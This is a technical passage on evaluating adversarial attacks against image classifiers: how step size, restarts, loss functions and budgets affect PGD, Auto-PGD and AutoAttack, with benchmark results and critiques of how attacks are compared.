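Step size and step count both vary in the table, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The tuned MNIST step is about two-thirds of the budget, which is long enough to jump over a narrow region of misclassified inputs when the loss is smooth. But Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing and logit squeezing can create many local maxima, and long steps may help an attack escape the small ones.

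Local maxima also explain why restarts mattered so much. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs on single images, and for some images only a few runs reached a loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Above that value the image is misclassified, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability. If one start in 1,000 leads to an error, 100 starts have only a 9.5% chance of finding one, while 10,000 starts are almost certain to.

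When scoring a defence, it is legitimate to try many settings and keep the most damaging result for each image, because the score remains an upper bound on true robust accuracy however many attacks are used. However, this can take a lot of computation. Without early stopping, the strongest MNIST attack needs two million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the default. Attacks that set their own step size reduce this computation, and AutoAttack, which includes two of them, has since lowered the scores of many published defences.

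### Comparing attacks that solve different problems

Comparing two attacks is harder than scoring one defence because the attacks may need different measures. A minimum-norm attack can keep enlarging the change to the input until the label flips, so its success rate is often close to 100% and the useful measure is the size of the change. Success rate is the useful measure for a fixed-budget attack, which tends to use its whole budget, ε.

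Suppose that every image needs a change of 0.02 to be misclassified, and that a fixed-budget attack and a minimum-norm attack both search perfectly. With ε = 0.01, the fixed-budget attack fails on every image. With ε = 0.05, it succeeds on every image, but its changes may be 2.5 times as large as those of the minimum-norm attack. Either choice of ε would make the fixed-budget attack look worse, even though both attacks search equally well.

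*TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares FGSM, fixed at ε = 0.01, with an attack that uses a second-order approximation of the network. The new attack, also called TEAM, raises its limit on the change by 0.01 at a time until the label changes. On MNIST with random target classes, FGSM succeeded on 45.3% of images and TEAM on 100%, but only TEAM could raise its limit after a failure.

They fixed PGD at a max-norm budget of 8/255 and reported its average Euclidean distortion on CIFAR-10 as 1.63, against 0.29 for TEAM. Under that budget, the largest possible Euclidean change to 3,072 values is

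(8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74

PGD used about 94% of the change its budget allowed. Fixed-budget attacks normally use most of their budget, so the comparison doesn't show that PGD needed a change that large. On MNIST, the same budget allows a change of at most 0.88, but the paper reports 5.17, so that run must have used a different budget or pixel scale.

TEAM did less well against attacks that also look for small changes. Qian and colleagues compared it with Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack on two datasets, using the easiest, a random and the hardest target class for each. TEAM's average distortion was smaller in three of the six cases and larger in the other three. They also removed JSMA's cap so that it ran until it succeeded. JSMA then changed fewer pixels than TEAM in all three MNIST cases, with 199.6 against 243.4 for a random target.

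Averaging distortion only over successful attacks can mislead, even when both attacks minimise distortion. Carlini and Wagner tested seven loss functions on the same 1,000 MNIST inputs with the same optimiser. For the hardest target class, one function had an average distortion of 2.93 and succeeded on 18% of inputs, while another had an average of 6.03 and succeeded on 100%. The first function looks twice as good on average distortion because the averages leave out failures. Counting each failure as infinite distortion and reporting the median would reveal the problem, because the first function's median would be infinite.

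Attacks can differ even more in computation than in distortion. For each input, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, while FGSM computes one gradient. They deliberately set the number of steps high, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result. Comparing the two attacks at these settings can show which finds smaller changes, but not which uses each gradient more efficiently.

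A fair comparison therefore holds several things constant:

- the network, the test images and the rule for choosing targets
- the norm and the pixel scale
- the measure, which can be success at the same budgets or the smallest successful change, with failures included
- the number of forward and backward passes through the network
- the effort spent on tuning each attack

The original version of Foolbox, a Python library of attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), makes FGSM comparable with minimum-norm attacks by searching for the shortest step that changes the label. Its iterative sign attack also searches for the step size that gives the smallest successful change. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge define robustness as the size of the smallest successful change, averaged over many inputs. Because any one attack may miss that change, they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping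 the smallest result for each input.

### AttackBench: equal budgets and an optimality index

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to enforce most of these conditions. Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns the correct label and a zero gradient. This halts the search without changing the attack's code. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, because some implementations return only the last one.

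Fixed-budget attacks must divide their passes among the values of ε that they try. With ten values, each run has about 100 gradient steps.

AttackBench scores an attack over the whole robustness curve instead of at one ε. It first builds the best known curve by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any attack found. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, ρ(0) the network's ordinary accuracy, A the area under the tested attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* the area under the best known curve. The optimality index is

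ξ = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) ÷ (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

An attack's score ξ on a network is 1 (100%) if it matches the best known change on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀. The global score is the average of ξ over several networks.

The area under a curve equals the average change per image, with a failure counted as ε₀ and an image that the network already gets wrong counted as zero. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the best known changes are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Then ε₀ = 0.04 and A* = 0.025. If an attack finds changes of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 and fails on the last image, A = 0.03 and

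ξ = (0.04 − 0.03) ÷ (0.04 − 0.025) ≈ 67%

The index depends heavily on the hardest image. If the last image needed a change of 0.4 instead of 0.04, the same attack would score 98%, even though it would still fail on that image and do no better on the others. A high index therefore does not guarantee that an attack is strong at the small budgets most papers use.

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks. They describe the total as more than 800 configurations, although the runs they itemise add up to 650. The results for the main max-norm attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks were:

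| Attack | Success with no limit on ε | Global optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, trying several target classes | 100% | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 100% | 97.5% |
| I-FGSM (Foolbox) | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 100% | 93.2% |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% |

I-FGSM came within three points of Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, so repeated sign steps can be strong when a search chooses ε and the attack has enough steps. But on a network whose defence obscures its gradients, Foolbox's I-FGSM scored 83.5%, while the best version of Auto-PGD scored 95.8%. FGSM used only 60 of its 2,000 passes because it takes only one step. The benchmark lists JSMA but gives no score for it.

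These rankings use each attack's default settings, except where the benchmark had to adapt those settings to its budget. A low rank may therefore reflect poor defaults rather than a poor method. Cinà and colleagues observe that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, but those attacks also differ from the rest in other ways.

Some entries also need caution. On the undefended network, one version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass and computed no gradients. Its 5.2% success rate probably comes from images the network already misclassified. The index formula should give it a score close to zero, but the benchmark lists 66.0%, above FGSM's 56.2%. The index is therefore best read alongside the success rate.

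### The same attack in different libraries

FGSM received the same average score in all five libraries that the benchmark tested. Its only numerical setting is ε, which the benchmark chose, so the libraries had little room to differ. PGD also has a step size, a step count and a starting rule, and its scores varied:

| Library | PGD on the undefended network | PGD on the network that obscures gradients | Average over five networks |
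|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 76.0% | 91.2% |
| TorchAttacks | 88.6% | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 81.7% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 77.4% | 86.6% | 88.2% |

The averages differ by only five points, but the spread on the undefended network is almost 20. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's PGD was the weakest on that network and the strongest on the one that obscures gradients, so no library's version was best on every network.

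Other attacks varied more. In the Euclidean norm, I-FGSM averaged 88% in Foolbox and 23% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues traced two large gaps between versions of Auto-PGD to particular defaults, which the table lists together with a difference in how two libraries handle FGSM:

| Setting | One default | Another default | Global optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε in FGSM | Foolbox (2017): the attack searches for it | CleverHans v2.1.0: a fixed parameter | not comparable |
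| Random starts in Auto-PGD | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: 5 | original code and AdvLib: 1 | 26% against 91% (CIFAR-10, sum of absolute changes) |
| Loss in Auto-PGD | original code: cross-entropy | AdvLib: a ratio of logit differences | 39% against 97% (ImageNet, max norm) |

Five random starts usually make an attack stronger, but here they used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could explore smaller budgets, so the better default depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. The explanations in the last two rows come from reading the code. Cinà and colleagues did not change one default at a time, so other differences between the versions may have contributed.

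Naming an attack and a library is therefore not enough to reproduce a result. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* states that users should report the version number, the attack and every parameter value. CleverHans releases a new major version when a bug fix changes benchmark results, so results are comparable only within one major version. Foolbox allows such changes in minor versions, so its users need to match both the major and minor version numbers.

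### Recording the whole path of an attack

A final accuracy doesn't show whether an attack was still making progress when it stopped. Durgule's study of August 2026 recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The accuracy figures use the worst of three random starts:

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
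|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half adversarial examples, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Half adversarial examples, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule recorded the loss, the angle between successive gradients and the first step at which the label changed. The average loss rose almost identically on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. But their accuracy at ε = 0.2 differs by 60 points, so Durgule concludes that loss curves are not a reliable measure of robustness.

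The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1. At that ε, the two networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses. A fair test would compare loss curves at ε = 0.2.

At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The two networks had nearly equal accuracy at the tested budget, so the steadiness of gradient directions is not a measure of robustness.

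Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks most clearly. This measure overlaps with robust accuracy, since the attack has failed on any image that it cannot get misclassified within 20 steps. It also depends on the step size, α. Halving α may roughly double the number of steps needed to reach the same error, so step counts mean little without it.

Such a record helps someone setting up an attack mainly by showing whether the loss has levelled off. Durgule reports that it levelled off before step 20 at both budgets, which suggests that more steps of the same size would have added little. The study used only one step rule, so it didn't test whether another step size would have reached a higher loss. The average loss can also level off while a few images are still moving toward misclassification.

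### Checks that expose a badly set attack

An iterative attack such as PGD should find at least as many errors as single-step FGSM within the same budget. If it finds fewer, its step size, step count or code is probably at fault. In AttackBench's Euclidean-norm results, the one-step attack averaged 37.9%, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's I-FGSM averaged 22.6%. AdvLib's PGD also scored below the one-step attack on two of the five networks.

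Passing this check is weak evidence, because FGSM is easy to beat. Every max-norm version of PGD in AttackBench beat FGSM on all five CIFAR-10 networks, even the one that scored only 77.4% on the undefended network. The evidence is even weaker for networks trained on FGSM examples, because these networks may resist FGSM but few other attacks. FGSM can also succeed by luck on individual images where a sound iterative attack fails, so evaluators should compare the attacks' totals across all images and count an image as broken if either attack breaks it.

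If doubling the number of steps N noticeably lowers accuracy, the shorter attack stopped too early, and the evaluator can keep doubling N until accuracy settles. Under a rule such as α = 2.5ε/N, doubling N also halves the step size α, so either change may have affected the score. Holding α constant isolates the effect of the extra steps, and separate runs can test other values of α.

If a robustness score stays the same as steps are added, the attack may only be stuck at a local maximum or alternating between two points. On Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST network with clean logit pairing, a tuned 200-step attack from one starting point reduced accuracy to 29.1%, and the same attack from 10,000 starting points reduced it to 4.1%. Evaluators therefore need to vary the starting point and step size as well as the number of steps.

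When pixels range from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of ε = 1 places no effective limit on the attack, because the attacker can replace any image with any other. A working iterative attack should then succeed on nearly every image. If it doesn't, the cause may be a bug, misleading gradients or a step size that stayed the same while ε grew, but this test can't distinguish among them.

FGSM can fail this check even when the code is correct. In AttackBench, it failed on 8.3% of images for one adversarially trained network at every ε the benchmark tried, because FGSM searches along only one line from each image. A poor attack can also pass easily. Foolbox's version of PGD that limits the sum of absolute changes succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image when ε had no limit, but its optimality was only 55.6% because it often needed much larger changes than other attacks.

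SPSA attacks a network without computing gradients. It estimates the direction of increasing loss by evaluating the network at randomly altered inputs. It uses less information than PGD, so it should not normally beat it. Mosbach and colleagues found that SPSA lowered accuracy further than default PGD on all seven defended networks, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, accuracy was 54.1% under SPSA and 70.6% under default PGD, a clear sign that the default settings were poor. But SPSA also greatly overestimated this network's robustness, since tuned PGD with restarts reduced its accuracy to 5.0%. Even if SPSA and default PGD had agreed, both scores could have been about 50 points too high.

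## Attacks that set the step size automatically

Before 2020, evaluators usually fixed a badly set PGD attack by tuning it by hand for each network. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends tuning the optimiser, the loss and the step size with a single starting point, then using the remaining compute for restarts. The result still depends on how carefully the evaluator tunes the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposes Auto-PGD, which reduces its step size when the loss stops rising. For a given threat model, the user sets only the number of iterations, N.

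### How Auto-PGD adjusts its steps

The first step has length 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. After that, each update has two parts:

z = Clip(xₙ + αₙ · sign(∇ₓJ(w, xₙ, y)))

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + 0.75(z − xₙ) + 0.25(xₙ − xₙ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary I-FGSM step. The second takes three-quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous movement, which is a form of momentum. The attack also stores the point with the highest loss so far and returns it at the end.

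At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

The second condition is meant to catch cycles. If the loss keeps cycling through 1, 2, 3 and 4, about three-quarters of the updates raise it, so the first condition may not apply even though the attack is making no progress. Whenever the attack halves the step, it returns to the best stored point, because shorter steps search a smaller area and should start from a promising place.

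The checkpoints are at iterations wⱼ = ⌈pⱼN⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up and

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval between checkpoints is 3% of N shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6% of N. For N = 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its initial step size at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 updates raise the loss.

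At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. Eight halvings would reduce it to 0.0625/255, but in the published pseudocode the check at iteration 99 comes after the last update, so an eighth halving would have no effect. The shortest step the attack can take is 0.125/255, one-sixteenth of the common fixed step of 2/255.

In the one-dimensional example used earlier for I-FGSM, the budget is 0.1, the loss peaks at 0.045, and the model is wrong only between 0.03 and 0.06. If we also assume that the loss falls equally fast on both sides of the peak, Auto-PGD moves from 0 to 0.1, then to −0.025, then to 0.0375, where the model is wrong. The attack stores this point and replaces it only with one closer to the peak. With ten or more iterations, it finds the error before its first checkpoint, so momentum and the stored point are enough here.

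### Comparison with fixed steps

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum on four defended networks for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with very small steps. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for every iteration budget N they tried, from 25 to 1,000. With a larger N, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the checkpoints are further apart and the attack spends longer taking large steps.

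They then compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks defended against max-norm attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table includes two alternatives to cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, and the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss rescales it.

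| Loss | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Average robust accuracy, momentum PGD with steps of ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The test behind the win counts is demanding, because an evaluator would need to run all six versions to know which was best for each network. But the average gain over the fixed rule that was most often best is only 0.8 to 1.9 points. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered Auto-PGD's average by 5.5 points, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule on these networks.

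Auto-PGD was outperformed mostly on networks where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. The table shows three of these networks, with an ordinary adversarially trained network for comparison. The PGD columns give results for the cross-entropy loss without momentum, and the last column gives the result of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks.

| Defence (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
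|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 59.16% | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.80% | 34.22% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |

Without momentum, a step of 2ε sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its range, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein compare this to a random search partly guided by the gradient. They suggest the attack works on these networks because the defences make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent. Auto-PGD starts with the same long step but shortens it when the loss stops rising, which is probably the wrong response if the local gradients are misleading. No step size in the comparison came close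 to AutoAttack's result on the first three networks.

### When the gradient vanishes

If a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be zero, and then no step size helps. Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities. The input gradient is

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

When p_y is close to 1, all the multipliers are close to zero. This wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because the attack uses only the sign. But a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't move.

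Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is 12 higher than the other's. The other class then has a probability of about 0.000006, which a computer can store. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the difference becomes 120 and the other class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic. A network can therefore look robust just because its logits are large. Defensive distillation made networks look robust to the probability version of JSMA in the same way.

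Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD and all six fixed-step versions of PGD reduced accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to the same 78.94%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD effective again. With the margin loss, the six fixed-step versions reduced accuracy to between 40.2% and 42.3%.

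*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the logits automatically. It divides them by the gap between the two largest logits, then multiplies them by a factor chosen at each iteration to minimise a bound on the rounding error. On the neural level sets network, 100 iterations reduced accuracy to 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and to 40.12% with the rescaled version. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.77%. Using a factor of 1 throughout gave almost the same results on every network, so dividing by the gap accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

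Their attack follows a preset step-size schedule, αᵢ = ε(1 + cos(πi/100)), which falls from 2ε to zero and doesn't adapt during the attack. On most CIFAR-10 networks it still came within 0.3 points of AutoAttack, which by their count uses at least 4,900 iterations. A decreasing schedule with a suitable loss may therefore be enough for ordinary adversarially trained networks. It is not always enough. On one network trained by a method called MMA, accuracy was 47.05% under the rescaled attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

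Logits can also be too small for cross-entropy to work well. All wrong classes then have similar probabilities, and the gradient moves the input towards all of them instead of towards the closest one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) strengthened PGD against one defence by multiplying the logits by a factor found by search (10 in the version it tested).

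### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that rescaling the logits could not change it:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −20/40, which is again −0.5, while cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to about 0.000000002. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither loss.

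The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and is positive only when the model misclassifies it. For a target class t, the numerator becomes z_y − z_t and the denominator becomes z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2, so the targeted version needs at least four classes.

On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. DLR is therefore the safer choice, but it isn't always stronger. On the neural level sets network, the best fixed-step attack with DLR left 44.45% accuracy, about four points more than the margin loss did. Yu and colleagues also found DLR weaker than plain cross-entropy on all five of their MNIST networks, by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

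### AutoAttack and the re-evaluation of published defences

AutoAttack combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two older attacks that work differently:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, run towards the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

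The first three attacks use 100 iterations per run. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. For randomized networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB because its adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them.

AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, with the same settings throughout. For 48 of the 49 networks without randomness, it found a lower accuracy under attack than the published figure. The gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which the original evaluators had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. AutoAttack also lowered the published figures for all nine randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

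The next table gives robust accuracy for some of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Replacement for the softmax cross-entropy training loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
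| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the ordinary adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks differed by at most half a point. On each of the others, at least one attack failed badly, though not always the same one. Across all the networks, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

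The last network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps abruptly as the input changes, and gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack's 18.50% was therefore still far too high, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one.

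### What "parameter-free" means

Auto-PGD and AutoAttack have many parameters, including the first step of 2ε, the two values of 0.75, the checkpoint constants 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06, the nine target classes and the 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein chose these values once and kept them for every network, dataset and norm. The attacks adapt only the step size to the network, and nothing guarantees that the constants are optimal, so *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) overstates the case when it says the ensemble "automatically selects optimal hyperparameters". *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) more accurately attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to its fixed hyperparameters.

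The checkpoint constants don't seem to need much tuning. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls them "magic numbers" and uses an automatic search to find alternatives for a related attack with the same kind of schedule. The resulting values, 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08, would put the checkpoints of a 100-step run at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, making the first phase almost twice as long as with the original constants. In tests on five networks with two losses, the new values lowered robust accuracy in nine of ten cases, but never by more than 0.21 points.

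Fixed constants make scores comparable. Two laboratories that run the standard version on the same network should get nearly the same result, and a defence can't score well because of a step size its designers chose. This holds only if nobody changes the settings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces the iterations from 100 to 40, drops FAB and tests a quarter of the images to save compute. It acknowledges that some borderline images survive the attack as a result. A 40-step run also differs from the first 40 steps of a standard run, because the first checkpoint moves from iteration 22 to iteration 9.

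A fixed test such as AutoAttack can't adapt to an unusual defence, and designers know in advance which attacks their network will face. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, for example, lost most of its AutoAttack score under an attack tailored to it.

### Searching for an attack automatically

Software can also tune the attack for each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool called A³ that searches over attack algorithms, their parameters, loss functions and changes to the network, such as removing a layer that obscures gradients. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries 64 attack configurations on 100 images, using earlier results to choose later trials, and keeps the best quarter. It doubles the number of images, tests the remaining configurations again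 and repeats until one is left. The tool finds up to three attacks, each chosen for the images that the previous ones failed to break.

A³ checks every adversarial example on the original network, so tuning on the test images doesn't invalidate its scores. When A³ chose the parameters of four older attacks, including FGSM and PGD, the result was on average 5.5% stronger than the best of the four with the library's default parameters.

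A³ beat AutoAttack by at least 3 points on 10 of 24 defences. The largest gain was on a defence that also rejects suspicious inputs. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 77.64%, while three attacks found by A³ reduced it to 39.54% and eight reduced it to 26.87%. On five of the strongest adversarially trained networks, however, the two tools differed by at most 0.08 points, and every attack A³ found was a variant of Auto-PGD. The standard constants therefore seem adequate for adversarially trained networks, while a search seems worthwhile for defences that add a new mechanism.

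The search also has hand-set limits, including the number of trials and the time allowed per image. On one graphics card, it took between 40 minutes and nearly 26 hours per defence. It can only combine components that someone has already programmed.

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for a minimum-norm attack. *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks* (2022) searches for the update formula and reports that formulas found on one defended network also worked well on others.

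### Scaling each pixel's step by its past gradients

Auto-PGD uses one step size for the whole image. AdaI-FGM, which Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Adapting Step-size*, gives each pixel its own. Tao and colleagues start from the observation that taking the sign of a gradient g is the same as dividing g by its absolute value, so I-FGSM already rescales each pixel's gradient, using only the current iteration. AdaI-FGM uses the whole history instead. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its main version moves a pixel at iteration t by

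α · gₜ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₜ²)

If a pixel's gradients over three iterations are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, I-FGSM moves it by α, α and −α. AdaI-FGM moves it by α, 0.62α and −0.30α, so a weak gradient in the opposite direction undoes less of the earlier progress. If the gradient stays constant, AdaI-FGM's steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the iteration number.

Tao and colleagues tested the method mainly for transfer. They crafted examples on Inception v3 with ten iterations at ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale:

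| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 21.2% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| AdaI-FGM | 99.9% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 34.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 44.0% | 40.8% | 35.1% |

AdaI-FGM roughly doubled I-FGSM's success rate on the other networks and matched MI-FGSM without using momentum. It did worse than MI-FGSM against three adversarially trained networks, with success rates of 5% to 10% compared with 6% to 14%.

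The method is only partly automatic, because it still needs a hand-set α. Tao and colleagues chose α from seven values between 1/128 and 1/2, and used a different value for each of their three versions of the attack. The comparison also somewhat favours AdaI-FGM, because I-FGSM ran with the restrictive α = ε/N, a rule Tao and colleagues chose not to apply to their own method. As with MI-FGSM, larger total changes may explain some of the improvement in transfer.

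Related methods adapt the step in other ways. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists attacks that use Nadam and AdaBelief, two optimisers for training networks. *SORA* (2026) describes a rule for adversarial training that shortens the step for images with large gradients.

### SDM: changing the objective during the attack

The newest alternative to Auto-PGD, Sequential Difference Maximization (*SDM*), keeps a fixed step size and changes the loss. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, but the model errs only when another class has a higher probability. In their example, the model gives the true class of one altered image a probability of 30.25% and the leading wrong class 20.24%, so it is still right, with a loss of 1.196. For another altered image, the probabilities are 34.74% and 57.45%, so the model is wrong even though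 the loss is lower, at 1.057. On one defended network, PGD failed on about 190 images on which an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss succeeded, and PGD's failed attempts had higher cross-entropy on average than the other attack's successful ones.

SDM divides its iterations into cycles of five stages, and each stage starts where the previous one stopped. The first stage lowers the true class's probability. Stages two to five use a ratio that rises when the leading wrong class gains on the true class. The ratio also rises when the second-, third-, fourth- or fifth-largest probability falls, depending on the stage. A 500-step attack has four cycles, with 25 steps per stage and a fixed step size of 2/255.

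The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that four defended ResNet-34 networks misclassified at ε = 8/255, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. PGD, the margin-loss attack and SDM each had 500 iterations, and Auto-PGD had ten runs of 50.

| Attack | Adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
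| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 53.24% | 51.39% |

SDM beat Auto-PGD by 1.5 to 5.3 points, but much of the gap probably comes from the loss function. On three of the four networks, the attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss also beat Auto-PGD by 3 to 4 points, which suggests that Auto-PGD was using cross-entropy. AutoAttack, which adds the targeted DLR loss, beat SDM on the same three networks. SDM's clearer advantage over AutoAttack is speed. It needed 15% to 20% of AutoAttack's computation and averaged only 0.25 points less over eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks.

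Liu and colleagues state that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget, but their figures show Auto-PGD slightly ahead at large budgets. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SDM led by 1.4 points at ε = 4/255, while Auto-PGD led by 0.3 points at 16/255 and 20/255.

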